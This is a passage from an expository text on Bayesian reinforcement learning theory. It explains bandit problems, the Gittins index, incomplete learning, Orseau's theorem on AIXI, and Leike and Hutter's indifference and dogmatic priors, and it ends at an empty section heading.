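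*Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) studies a continuous-time version of the choice between a safe and a risky arm. There, the agent learns the risky arm's type in the limit if and only if it spends infinite time on that arm. Under the optimal policy, this requires the agent's belief to always stay above the boundary at which it gives up. In the example with $\gamma = 0.9$, that happens with probability 3/4 if B is good and with probability 0 if B is bad. The agent therefore never becomes sure that a bad arm is bad, but this doesn't reduce its reward.

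### The Gittins index and Rothschild's seller

Comparing each arm with a sure payment also solves the problem of choosing among several unknown arms. Dynamic programming, which works backwards through all possible sequences of results, can solve such problems in principle but usually takes far too much computation. According to *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017), John Gittins showed in 1979 that the discounted problem has a much simpler solution, in which the agent calculates one number for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest.

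This number, the Gittins index, is the sure payment per step that would make the agent indifferent between taking the payment for ever and pulling the arm with the option of switching to the payment later. It equals

$$G = \max_{\tau \ge 1}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^k r_k\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^k\right]},$$

where $r_k$ is the reward from the arm's pull number $k$, counted from now, and $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop that may depend on the results. *Reinforcement Learning for Markovian Bandits* (2021) describes the index as the arm's maximal reward density over time. Because the agent can calculate it for one arm at a time, the work grows only in proportion to the number of arms. *The Gittins Index* (2025) states the optimality result in both directions: a policy is optimal if and only if it always selects an arm of maximal index.

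For the arm that pays always 1 or always 0, the best stopping rule is to leave after a first reward of 0 and otherwise to stay for ever. This gives

$$G = \frac{w}{1-\gamma+\gamma w}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the index is 0.465 for $w = 0.08$, below A's sure reward of 0.5, and 0.526 for $w = 0.10$, above it. The immediate expected reward is only 0.08 or 0.10, and the rest of the index comes from the chance to learn that the arm is good and keep using it.

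*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) applies the bandit problem to a seller who does not know how demand responds to price. Each price is an arm, and the result of each pull is whether a customer buys. Rothschild showed that a seller who experiments optimally has a positive probability of settling on the worse of two prices forever.

An arm's index depends only on its own results, so it changes only when the agent pulls that arm. Suppose that two arms succeed with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, and that an unlucky start has pushed the better arm's index down to 0.55. The agent switches to the worse arm. As results accumulate, the agent has less left to learn about the worse arm, and that arm's index approaches its success rate of 0.6. With positive probability, the worse arm's index never falls below 0.55. In that case, the better arm's index stays at 0.55 and the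 agent never pulls that arm again.

Economists call this incomplete learning. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) gives a simple proof for the discounted bandit problem, extending Rothschild's result beyond two arms with binary outcomes. The paper also extends work by Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram, who allowed general reward distributions but assumed that the prior covers only finitely many possibilities.

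Discounting is essential to these results. Kelly, in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One*, showed that as the discount factor approaches 1, the optimal policy for arms with binary outcomes tends to the rule of pulling the arm with the fewest failures so far. Any arm with a success rate below 1 eventually fails again, so under this rule every arm gets another turn. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) therefore calls it a myth that the Gittins index leads to incomplete learning, since this holds only with discounting. But complete learning does not guarantee high rewards. With success rates of 0.7 and 0.6, an agent that always followed the fewest-failures rule would give about 43 per cent of its pulls to the worse arm.

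### When the chosen action also teaches about the others

In the bandits above, pulling one arm reveals nothing about another. A link between the arms can prevent the failure. In *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis studied arms whose expected rewards are all linear functions of a single unknown number. Pulling any informative arm then helps the agent estimate the rewards of all the others, and the optimal policy eventually settles on the best arm, even with discounting.

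A link of this kind is not always enough. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, consider a decision maker who does not know the intercept or slope of a straight line. In their pricing example, demand equals the intercept plus the slope times the price, plus random noise. The seller can choose any price in an interval, updates a Gaussian prior by Bayes' rule and fully accounts for the value of information.

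A seller has to vary the price to learn the slope of the demand line, because sales at one fixed price show only the line's height at that price. In the model, each observation adds precision to the slope estimate roughly in proportion to the squared distance between the current price and the average of past prices. Once the seller's beliefs are fairly concentrated, the value of information from a small price experiment shrinks along with its cost. The price variations that remain worthwhile shrink toward zero so quickly that the total information about the slope stays finite. Kaji and colleagues prove that if the true demand line is drawn from the seller's prior, then for every discount factor below 1 the slope estimate converges to a wrong number with probability 1.

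Their simulations suggest how much the prior can matter. The true slope was −1, and the simulated sellers looked 28 periods ahead with a discount factor of 0.6. After 1,000 periods, the median estimate was −1.57 among sellers whose prior was centred on −1.5, and −0.66 among those who started from −0.5. If a seller with one of these median estimates forecasts sales correctly at its own price and thinks that price is the best, it would charge about 0.39 (for −1.57) or 0.60 (for −0.66) instead of the optimal 0.50. Its profit would be about 5 or 4 per cent too low, respectively. This loss is permanent but much smaller than that of the agent that never tries a good arm B, which misses half the available reward.

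Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, had already found that under broad conditions, the beliefs of an optimal discounted learner converge, but not necessarily to the truth. Complete learning is optimal in some problems but not in others.

### Orseau's theorem

AIXI is also subject to incomplete learning, even though its class of environments is much larger than those in the bandit and demand-line examples. Orseau proved this in 2010, refuting Hutter's conjecture, and published a further version of the result in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

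Leike's short proof uses an environment $\mu$ with two actions. Staying put gives a reward of 0.5, while leaving starts a detour that gives no reward and ends back at the start. The best policy in $\mu$ is therefore always to stay put. A detour that begins at step $t$ lasts for the effective horizon $H_t(1/t)$, so at most a fraction $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight is left when it ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a detour takes 44 steps if it begins at step 100 and 88 steps if it begins at step 10,000.

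The proof shows that a Bayes-optimal agent in $\mu$ makes only finitely many detours:

1. Suppose that the agent makes infinitely many. Whenever it sets out at some step $t$, the value it really obtains from there is at most $1/t$.
2. By on-policy convergence, the agent's forecast of its own value approaches the value it really obtains. At the starts of later and later detours, its forecast must therefore approach zero.
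3. Since $\mu$ is deterministic and has predicted everything the agent has seen, its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight $w(\mu)$. Staying put is worth 0.5 in $\mu$, so its value in the mixture is always at least $0.5\,w(\mu)$.
4. A Bayes-optimal agent never follows a policy whose value in the mixture is lower than that of an available alternative. Its forecast can therefore never fall below $0.5\,w(\mu)$, which contradicts step 2.

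If $\mu$ has a prior weight of one in a thousand, for example, staying put is always worth at least 0.0005 to the agent. The actual value of a detour that begins after step 2,000 is less than that. The agent could still take the detour if it wrongly expected a reward at the end, but on-policy convergence rules out such errors in the long run.

Let $t_0$ be a step after the last detour. A second environment, $\nu$, is identical to $\mu$ before $t_0$, but from then on leaving leads immediately to a reward of 1 at every step. A program for $\nu$ needs only the program for $\mu$ and the number $t_0$, and does not have to compute when the agent will stop exploring. So $\nu$ is computable, and the prior gives it positive weight.

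The agent's history is the same in $\nu$ as in $\mu$, because the environments do not differ before $t_0$ and afterwards the agent always stays put, which gives a reward of 0.5 in both. The ratio of the two environments' posterior weights therefore never changes. From $t_0$ on, the agent's value in $\nu$ is always 0.5, while the best attainable value is 1. The long-run average of the gap is therefore also 0.5, so the agent is not even weakly asymptotically optimal. Leike reports that Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", in which the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and misses any later change.

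The proof requires only that the prior gives $\mu$ positive weight and that the agent changes its weights by Bayes' rule alone. Giving more weight to environments like $\nu$, in which leaving becomes the better choice after some step, may make the agent explore for longer but does not prevent the failure. The agent still eventually stops exploring, and it fails in an environment that changes after that. The theorem therefore covers every fixed prior that gives positive weight to all computable environments, not just AIXI's. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "somewhat surprising", because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

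Lattimore and Hutter used a similar pair of environments to prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. In the first environment, "up" always pays 0.5 and "down" pays 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down", because each run that covers a quarter of the remaining discount weight would limit its value to at most 3/8. In the second environment, such a run unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". The policy never chooses "down" for long enough to unlock this reward, so its value falls short of optimal by at least 1/4.

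No deterministic policy meets the strong standard, Bayes-optimal or not. The weak standard does distinguish Bayes-optimal agents from some other deterministic policies, at least under geometric discounting, for which Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly asymptotically optimal agent by adding extra exploration to an agent similar to AIXI. Optimism about untested hypotheses is another remedy. Under the weights $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$, they proved that no deterministic policy meets even the weak standard, because the agent has to explore for periods as long as the time it has already run, and these take up too large a fraction of the total time.

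### Whether the agent has made a mistake

The abstract of Orseau's 2013 paper calls AIXI suboptimal "in a certain sense" but describes its behaviour as "still the most rational one". When the agent stops making detours, it has already weighted the possible benefit of a later detour by its posterior probability and found this benefit too small to justify the expected loss of reward. Cohen and colleagues also consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring, because exploration can be dangerous.

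The model of Kaji and colleagues supports this reply. Their seller knows its prior, its model and its policy before it begins, and can work out from these that it will almost certainly end up with a wrong estimate of the slope. It knowingly gives up the information because any policy with a positive chance of learning the slope completely has a lower expected discounted profit under the same prior.

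The reply seems right as a defence of the agent, but it takes the prior as given, and the designer had to choose the prior. Suppose a designer gives an agent the prior probability $w = 0.08$ that arm B is good but personally considers a good and a bad B equally likely. Never trying B is optimal under the agent's prior, but by the designer's own beliefs it has an expected value of only 0.5, compared with 0.725 for an agent that tries B.

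The designer could avoid this mismatch by giving the agent their own beliefs. A shopkeeper with years of sales records may be able to do this. With a universal prior, the weights come from program lengths on some reference machine, and few people would claim to know whether an untried action should get 8 or 10 per cent. The agent is Bayes-optimal either way, so Bayes-optimality does not help the designer choose. The same problem arises with the discount factor. A designer who chose $\gamma = 0.9$ for convenience but cares equally about all future years would want the agent to try B even at much lower probabilities.

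A Bayes-optimal agent can fail in a bandit even if the environment never changes. In the example with $\gamma = 0.9$, it abandons an arm with a success rate of 2/3 a quarter of the time, even though it gave the true success rate a prior probability of one half. The environment $\nu$ could be called contrived, because it changes just after the agent has stopped looking. Such an environment usually has a tiny prior weight, and a designer who shares the prior may accept the loss there. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* makes a related point about clinical trials and similar problems with a fixed number of trials. The Bayes-optimal design does best on average under its prior, but other designs produce more successes for some true success rates.

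The designer also cannot rely on noticing the error from the agent's performance, because an agent that has settled on A produces the same records whether B is good or bad. To find out whether B is good, the designer has to get B tried some other way.

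## Why a prior that says little still decides early behaviour

A relatively uninformative prior, which gives positive weight to every environment in a broad class and favours none strongly, still determines what the agent does early on. If the prior is nearly neutral between the available actions, very slight differences in its weights determine which action is Bayes-optimal. A designer might use such a prior to guard against a bad choice, hoping that evidence will then guide the agent, but most of the discounted reward comes before much evidence has arrived.

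### How much value the first steps carry

Under geometric discounting, the steps after the first $k$ carry a share $\gamma^k$ of the total weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 100 steps carry 63 per cent of the weight and the first 459 carry 99 per cent. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* uses a lemma that applies this to policies. If two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ act in the same way for the first $k$ steps, then in every environment $\nu$ their initial values satisfy

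$$\left|V_\nu^{\pi_1} - V_\nu^{\pi_2}\right| \le \frac{\Gamma_{k+1}}{\Gamma_1}.$$

The two policies earn the same expected rewards during the first $k$ steps. Their values after that lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1, and this difference counts in proportion to the remaining weight.

An agent could therefore copy AIXI's first 459 actions from a lookup table, repeat a single action forever after, and still come within 0.01 of AIXI's initial value in every environment. The table would be astronomically large, because it needs an entry for every possible history. By contrast, an agent that earns nothing in its first 100 steps has an initial value of at most 0.37, even if it acts perfectly from then on.

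The first steps still matter most to the initial value when the agent's horizon grows over time. With the weights $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$, the share of the total weight left after $k$ steps is $1/(k+1)$, so the first 99 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight. A Bayes-optimal agent with these weights eventually learns to act optimally in ergodic Markov decision processes, but it learns too late to add much to the value calculated at the first step.

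The agent also can't learn much in so short a time. Suppose that each percept is a single bit and that the agent considers $2^{1000}$ deterministic environments equally likely. Each percept rules out half of the remaining environments on average, so the agent needs about 1,000 percepts to identify the true one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, only 0.004 per cent of the value then remains. An agent can often act well without fully identifying its environment, but until it learns something relevant, it can rely only on its prior. Leike's underlying reason why Bayes-optimal agents can keep their initial bias is that they rely heavily on the prior at the start and then explore too little to correct it.

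### A prior under which the agent can learn nothing useful

A uniform prior over all deterministic environments is one way to try to express complete ignorance. Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and its only percept is a reward of 0 or 1. A deterministic environment is a list of rewards, with one entry for each sequence of actions the agent might have taken. For a lifetime of two steps, the list has six entries, for the sequences 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. There are $2^6 = 64$ such lists, and the uniform prior gives each a weight of 1/64.

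Suppose the agent takes action 1 and receives a reward of 1. This rules out the 32 environments with a 0 in that entry. Of the 32 that remain, 16 give a reward for taking action 1 again and 16 do not. The split is the same for action 0. The agent's experience therefore gives it no reason to prefer either action.

The same happens with any finite lifetime. Every new step makes the sequence of actions longer, so it leads to an entry the agent has never seen. Under the uniform prior, this entry is independent of all the others, so the next reward is 1 with probability 1/2 whatever the agent has done and seen. Even if action 1 has given reward 1 a hundred times in a row, the agent expects no more reward from it than from action 0. The agent has ruled out all but one in $2^{100}$ of the environments, but for any future sequence of actions, half of the remaining environments give reward 1 at the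 next step and half give 0. Every policy has a value of 1/2, so every policy is Bayes-optimal.

Averaging over all these environments produces a mixture that behaves like a very simple environment, $\lambda$, which flips a fair coin for each reward and ignores the agent's actions. An infinite class has no uniform prior, since equal positive weights would add up to infinity, but $\lambda$ is still well defined for an endless lifetime. It is also computable, so every universal prior gives it some weight.

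An agent can learn if its prior assumes that the environment has some regularity. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) studies a uniform prior over the transition probabilities of a process with $n$ states and $m$ actions, where each state has a known reward. Each time the agent takes a given action in a given state, the probabilities of the next state are the same, so past results help the agent predict future ones.

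Before any data arrive, though, this prior is also neutral. Harwood and colleagues prove that each of the $m^n$ deterministic policies that depend only on the current state is the unique best policy in an equal share of the environments. With 10 states and 4 actions, each policy is best in about one millionth of them. The proof pairs each environment where one policy is best with one where another is best, by swapping the transition probabilities of the actions on which the two policies differ. The result extends to any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabelled. This symmetry also makes all first actions tie, so even a slight departure from it can determine which one the agent takes.

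### How a tiny preference determines the whole policy

Let $\rho$ be any other belief about the environment. It may be a single environment or a mixture of many. Combine it with the coin-flipping environment $\lambda$, giving $\rho$ a small weight $\delta$:

$$\xi = (1-\delta)\,\lambda + \delta\,\rho.$$

Since values average across a mixture and every policy has a value of 1/2 in $\lambda$, its initial value in $\xi$ is

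$$V_\xi^\pi = \frac{1-\delta}{2} + \delta\,V_\rho^\pi.$$

The first term is the same for every policy, so for any $\delta > 0$, however small, a policy maximizes $V_\xi^\pi$ exactly when it maximizes $V_\rho^\pi$.

This remains true as the agent collects data. After a history $h$, the posterior weight of $\rho$ changes from $\delta$ to some other number $\delta_h$, and

$$V_\xi^\pi(h) = \frac{1-\delta_h}{2} + \delta_h\,V_\rho^\pi(h).$$

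Again, $\lambda$ adds the same amount for every policy, so as long as $\rho$ gives positive probability to what the agent has seen, the agent acts just as it would if it believed $\rho$ completely. The 1/2 depends on the rewards being fair coin flips, but the argument works for any $\lambda$ in which the percepts do not depend on the actions.

For example, let $\delta = 0.001$ and take the heaven-and-hell pair, where action 1 leads to heaven in $\mu_1$ and to hell in $\mu_0$. One agent has $\rho = \mu_1$, and the other has $\rho = \mu_0$. For the first agent, action 1 has the value

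$$0.999 \times 0.5 + 0.001 \times 1 = 0.5005,$$

and action 0 has the value 0.4995, so it chooses action 1. For the second agent, the two numbers are the other way round, and it chooses action 0.

For any sequence of actions and any event, the two agents' probabilities differ by at most 0.001. But if the true environment is $\mu_1$, the first agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and the second receives 0. Reducing $\delta$ to one in a billion would bring their beliefs even closer without changing either agent's choice.

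The weights inside $\rho$ can also be almost balanced. If $\rho$ gives 51 per cent to $\mu_1$ and 49 per cent to $\mu_0$, the values of the two actions differ by only 0.00002, but the agent still chooses action 1.

By the agent's own beliefs, these choices hardly matter. Switching to any other policy lowers its value in $\xi$ by at most $\delta$, because policies differ in value only under $\rho$. A designer who thinks the rewards are almost certainly coin flips can accept this. But a designer who chose the uniform part to express ignorance probably expects the agent's actions to have some effect. All of the agent's beliefs about such effects are in $\rho$, and the 99.9 per cent weight on $\lambda$ does not moderate them.

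This result is exact only because all policies have exactly the same value in $\lambda$. In a realistic broad prior, the values will usually differ a little. Suppose that they differ by at most $\eta$ in the broad part. Then a policy $\pi$ still beats another policy $\pi'$ if

$$\delta\left(V_\rho^{\pi} - V_\rho^{\pi'}\right) > (1-\delta)\,\eta.$$

In the heaven-and-hell case, the first agent still chooses action 1 for any $\eta$ up to 0.001 when $\delta = 0.001$, and up to about 0.11 when $\delta = 0.1$. More generally, the closer the broad part comes to being neutral between policies, the smaller the preference that can determine the agent's behaviour.

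A broad prior may be almost neutral about an untried action because it contains both environments where the action turns out well and similar ones where it turns out badly. Sunehag and Hutter give an example with six states in a row. The agent starts in the first, where the reward is 0. The next four each give −1, and the last gives +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. Neither environment is simpler than the other, so a simplicity prior does not favour the good one.

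If the two environments have equal weight, the agent weighs an uncertain reward at the far end against the certain loss from walking there. If it reaches the end and finds a reward of −1, it can walk back. Under geometric discounting, the walk is worthwhile only if $2\gamma^4 + \gamma^9 > 2$, which requires a discount factor above about 0.93. In the good environment, the best policy is to walk to the end and stay there if $\gamma$ is above 0.84. For discount factors between these two values, an agent in the good environment never leaves the first state, even though its prior does not favour the bad one.

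### The indifference prior

A universal prior can be completely neutral between all policies, even though it favours environments with short programs, most of which follow clear rules. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, and they call such a prior the indifference prior. Their result answers a possible objection from defenders of universal priors, that nobody proposes to put 99.9 per cent of the weight on coin flips.

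The construction assumes that the agent has a finite lifetime of $m$ steps and does not care about any later rewards. Let $U$ be an ordinary universal machine, which runs a program $p$ and feeds it the agent's actions. The new machine $U'$ splits each of its programs into two parts, a string $s$ of $m$ bits followed by a program $p$. It then runs $p$ on $U$, but first combines the actions with $s$ by the operation xor, which flips an action if the corresponding bit of $s$ is 1 and leaves it alone if the bit is 0:

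$$U'(s\,p,\;a_{1:t}) = U(p,\;a_{1:t}\ \mathrm{xor}\ s_{1:t}).$$

After step $m$, the machine passes on all actions unchanged. $U'$ is still universal, because putting $m$ zeros in front of any program makes $U'$ run it exactly as $U$ would.

With a lifetime of one step, $U'$ has two versions of the program for $\mu_1$. The version that starts with 0 behaves like $\mu_1$, and the version that starts with 1 swaps the actions, so it behaves like $\mu_0$. Both versions have the same length and therefore the same weight, which makes heaven equally likely after either action.

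With two steps, there are four versions of each program. If the agent takes the actions 00, the four strings turn them into 00, 01, 10 and 11. If it takes 01, they become 01, 00, 11 and 10, the same four sequences in a different order. In general, the underlying program receives every possible sequence of actions with equal weight, whatever the agent does. The probabilities of the first $m$ percepts therefore do not depend on the agent's actions. Since only these percepts affect the agent's value, all policies have the same value, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

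Unlike the uniform prior, the indifference prior does not make the percepts unpredictable. If the rewards alternate between 0 and 1 regardless of the actions, an agent with this prior can discover the pattern, just as a Solomonoff predictor would. It can even work out afterwards whether $U'$ flipped its earlier actions. But the next bit of $s$ is always a fresh coin flip, so this knowledge never helps the agent choose its next action.

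The same approach nearly works with an endless lifetime. Suppose a designer discounts with $\gamma = 0.99$ and uses the machine built for $m = 459$. All policies have the same expected rewards during the first 459 steps, so every policy comes within 0.01 of the best value in the mixture.

A tiny preference can also determine the policy here. Leike and Hutter note that adding some weight to any environment in the class turns one universal mixture into another, so a universal prior can be 99.9 per cent indifference prior and 0.1 per cent some environment $\rho$. Over a lifetime of $m$ steps, a policy is Bayes-optimal under this prior exactly when it is optimal in $\rho$. Their dogmatic prior, under which the agent risks hell if it departs from a chosen policy, can control behaviour even if the agent's lifetime is not finite.

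Leike and Hutter call their choice of $U'$ "unnatural". Its shortest program has more than $m$ bits, and the machine has to match the agent's lifetime, so the proof fails if the lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

Ruling out such machines takes some care, however, because $U'$ is easy to describe on $U$. The description needs little more than $U$ itself and the number $m$, and specifying a lifetime of a million steps adds only a few bits. Translating in the opposite direction shows that $U'$ is artificial, because $U'$ needs $m$ extra bits to imitate $U$, a million in this case. A rule requiring short translations in both directions would exclude $U'$, but only after someone had chosen $U$ as the standard. The indifference prior shows that a prior can be universal and favour short programs yet give no guidance about how to act, but it does not show that AIXI is indifferent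 on a machine that people would normally choose.

### No free lunch, and the appeal to simplicity

The no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning describe similar situations. They state that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem gets equal weight. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the first versions in the 1990s.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with a person who tries to predict each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days, there are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty breakfasts, and 128 prediction algorithms. Every algorithm makes no errors on one of the eight sequences, one error on three, two errors on three, and three errors on the last. Averaged over the eight sequences, every algorithm therefore has an error rate of one half, including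 the one that always predicts the opposite of what has happened so far.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the general proof for classification, using the same independence that made the uniform prior over environments useless. Under a uniform distribution, the labels an algorithm has seen carry no information about the rest. Someone with this prior who had seen a blue sky for a thousand years would think a green sky as likely as a blue one tomorrow.

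The version for optimization is closer to the problem of an acting agent, because an optimizer chooses its own data. It tests one option after another, such as different drug mixtures, and tries to find the best quickly. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, report that all optimizers perform equally well by every measure exactly when any two problems that contain the same results in a different arrangement have the same probability. For example, if exactly one of three mixtures works and each is equally likely to be that one, every order of testing takes two tests on average to find it.

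Many authors reply that the uniform average is the wrong average to use. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind it misguided and absurd for real situations. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that a preference for simple answers is enough to learn from simple data, and that very complex data are extremely rare in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also reject the claim that all algorithms are equally good, because assuming a uniform distribution amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

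The reply is convincing for the uniform prior, but a simplicity prior helps less than one might hope. Lattimore and Hutter prove that under Solomonoff's prior some classification algorithm does better than chance when it has seen all but a fixed number of the labels, a result they call "extremely weak". For optimization, Everitt and colleagues show that the universal prior makes some algorithms better than others, but that under weak assumptions no computable algorithm finds the maximum much faster than random search. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) collects results that do not depend on any average. In each of several models of learning patterns in streams of bits, every learner fails on some task that another learner can master.

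Lattimore and Hutter also give an example in which the choice of data matters more than the preference for simplicity. There are sixteen strings of four bits, and the correct label of each is its first bit. A learner that sees the labels of the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably conclude that every label is 0, which is the simplest rule consistent with its data. It then mislabels all eight remaining strings. If coin tosses decide which labels the learner sees, the learner will very probably find the right rule. An acting agent can end up in the first learner's position because its prior influences which data it collects.

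The indifference prior also shows why favouring simplicity helps less with choosing actions than with prediction. Lattimore and Hutter note that some non-uniform distributions with certain symmetries make all algorithms equally good, but that Solomonoff's prior lacks those symmetries. The xor construction adds a symmetry between actions to a universal prior. Changing the universal machine alters the error bound in prediction by at most a constant, but for an agent with a finite lifetime it can give every policy the same value under the prior.

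Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that every algorithm that uses only data must contain some bias, and that one can justify a learning method only relative to the assumptions it receives as input. Bayes-optimality is such a justification, with the prior as the input.

### When the influence of the prior fades

The derivation with $\lambda$ and $\rho$ shows that a small part of the prior can determine the agent's entire policy, but that policy may still respond to evidence. The sooner the agent can correct a mistaken preference, the less time that preference does harm.

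Suppose that one of two actions pays 1 per step and the other pays 0, and that the agent's first choice binds it for $d$ steps. After that, it may choose again. With $d = 1$, this is an ordinary bandit, and if the choice binds for ever, it is the heaven-and-hell pair. An agent that starts with the wrong action sees its mistake after one step but can correct it only after $d$ steps, so it loses a share $1-\gamma^d$ of the total value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the losses are:

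| Steps for which the first choice binds | Value lost if the prior favours the wrong action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 459 | 99% |
| For ever | 100% |

A large weight on coin flips does not delay the correction. Suppose the prior gives 0.999 to $\lambda$, 0.0006 to the environment where action 0 pays, and 0.0004 to the one where action 1 pays. The agent first chooses action 0. If it receives a reward of 0, it rules out the environment where action 0 pays and switches to action 1 as soon as it can. It still gives $\lambda$ more than 0.999 after that reward, but $\lambda$ has no effect on its choice.

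With a growing horizon, an agent loses a smaller share of the remaining value if it makes the same mistake later. Under the weights $1/(t(t+1))$, a wrong choice that binds the agent for 100 steps loses it 99 per cent of the remaining value at the first step but only 1 per cent at step 10,000. A prior can therefore determine most of an agent's initial value without preventing the agent from acting almost optimally later.

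The most favourable case is one where evidence is easy to gather, actions are reversible and the horizon grows without limit, as in the ergodic Markov decision processes to which Hutter applied the self-optimizing theorem. Leike stresses that the agent's mixture has to be over a class of such environments. A true environment that allows recovery from mistakes is not enough, because the agent's exploration depends on what it believes about the risks.

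In the earlier choice between the sure arm A and the unknown arm B, a 40 per cent chance that B always gives reward 1 was enough for the agent to try it, because it could return to A after one bad pull. Suppose the other 60 per cent is instead the chance that the first pull of B leads to hell. Trying B then has an expected reward of only 0.4 per step, less than A's 0.5, so the agent stays with A even if B would in fact always give reward 1. A longer horizon would not change this choice, because the loss is permanent and grows with the horizon.

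## Priors that make almost any policy Bayes-optimal

An agent that thinks the first pull of an arm will probably lead to hell never pulls it, so it never finds out whether it was right. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter use this idea to build a universal prior they call the dogmatic prior. It gives high probability to an environment that sends the agent to hell if it departs from a policy the designer chose. Under this prior, AIXI follows the chosen policy, however bad, unless it expects almost no reward from doing so.

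### An environment that punishes every deviation

The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$, a computable deterministic policy $\pi$ and a small positive number $\varepsilon$. From these, Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ with two rules:

- While the agent takes only the actions that $\pi$ would take, $\nu$ produces percepts with exactly the same probabilities as $\xi$.
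- From the agent's first deviation onwards, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 at every step.

A program that can compute $\pi$ and approximate $\xi$ from below can also approximate $\nu$, so $\nu$ belongs to AIXI's class of environments. The dogmatic prior puts most of its weight on $\nu$ and the rest on the original mixture:

$$\xi' = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\,\nu + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,\xi.$$

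With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\nu$ gets 99 per cent of the weight. (The paper uses the weights $1/2$ and $\varepsilon/2$, which have the same ratio and lead to the same behaviour.) The new mixture is still universal because its small share of $\xi$ gives every environment in the class a positive weight.

Suppose the agent has obeyed $\pi$ throughout a history $h$. Both $\nu$ and $\xi$ gave the percepts in $h$ the same probability, so $\xi'$ did too. The posterior weight of $\nu$ is therefore

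$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi'(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon},$$

which is the prior weight. After a million obedient steps, an agent with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ still gives the threat a probability of 99 per cent.

The agent does learn other things, which is easier to see in Leike's later version of the proof. Each environment in the class gets a partner that behaves identically while the agent follows $\pi$ and punishes any deviation. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an environment with a prior weight of 0.2 keeps 0.002 and its partner gets 0.198. Evidence can move weight from one pair to another, so the agent learns which pair describes its surroundings. But the two members of a pair behave identically under $\pi$, so the odds stay at 99 to 1 in favor of the punishing partner.

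It remains to compare the value of obeying with the value of deviating. Along $\pi$, the two parts of the mixture agree, so obeying has the value $V_\xi^\pi(h)$. If the agent takes some other action $\beta$, $\nu$ contributes nothing and $\xi$ contributes at most 1 times its weight:

$$V_{\xi'}^*(h\beta) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 \;<\; \varepsilon.$$

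So whenever $V_\xi^\pi(h) > \varepsilon$, the action $\pi$ prescribes is the only Bayes-optimal one. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $V_\xi^\pi(h) = 0.02$, the agent follows $\pi$ even if, according to $\xi$, another action would certainly lead to heaven.

If the agent deviated once and then received any reward above 0, the posterior weight of $\nu$ would fall to zero, and the agent would act from then on like an ordinary AIXI with the mixture $\xi$. Under the dogmatic prior, it never carries out this test. The prior can prevent even the first exploratory action, whereas in Orseau's proof a Bayes-optimal agent may explore for a long time before it stops.

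### One arm for ever, and two wrong bits in three

In a bandit, the dogmatic prior can keep AIXI pulling any arm with a positive expected reward. Suppose that one arm always gives reward 0.1 and another always gives 0.9, that $\pi$ always pulls the first arm, and that $\varepsilon = 0.01$. If the agent expects more than 0.01 from $\pi$ at the start, it pulls the first arm. Its expectation then approaches 0.1 by on-policy convergence, so it never switches and gets 0.8 less per step than the second arm would give. In a Markov decision process, the prior can keep the agent in any loop of states that provides some reward.

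Leike and Hutter also consider a prediction task, in which the agent guesses the next bit of a sequence and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. Let $\pi$ be a policy that gets every third bit right and the other two wrong. An agent with the corresponding dogmatic prior has an average reward of 1/3, while guessing at random earns 1/2. On-policy convergence applies here too, so the agent comes to predict that two of its next three guesses will earn nothing. It makes those guesses anyway, because a correct one would be a deviation. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of $\pi$ is lowest just after a correct guess, when two wrong ones come next, and even then it is

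$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^3} \approx 0.30,$$

far above $\varepsilon$.

The same change of machine would hardly affect a Solomonoff predictor. With $\varepsilon = 1/1024$, programs become about 10 bits longer, so the bound on the predictor's errors rises by about 10, whereas the agent makes two errors in every three steps forever.

### Where the threat fails

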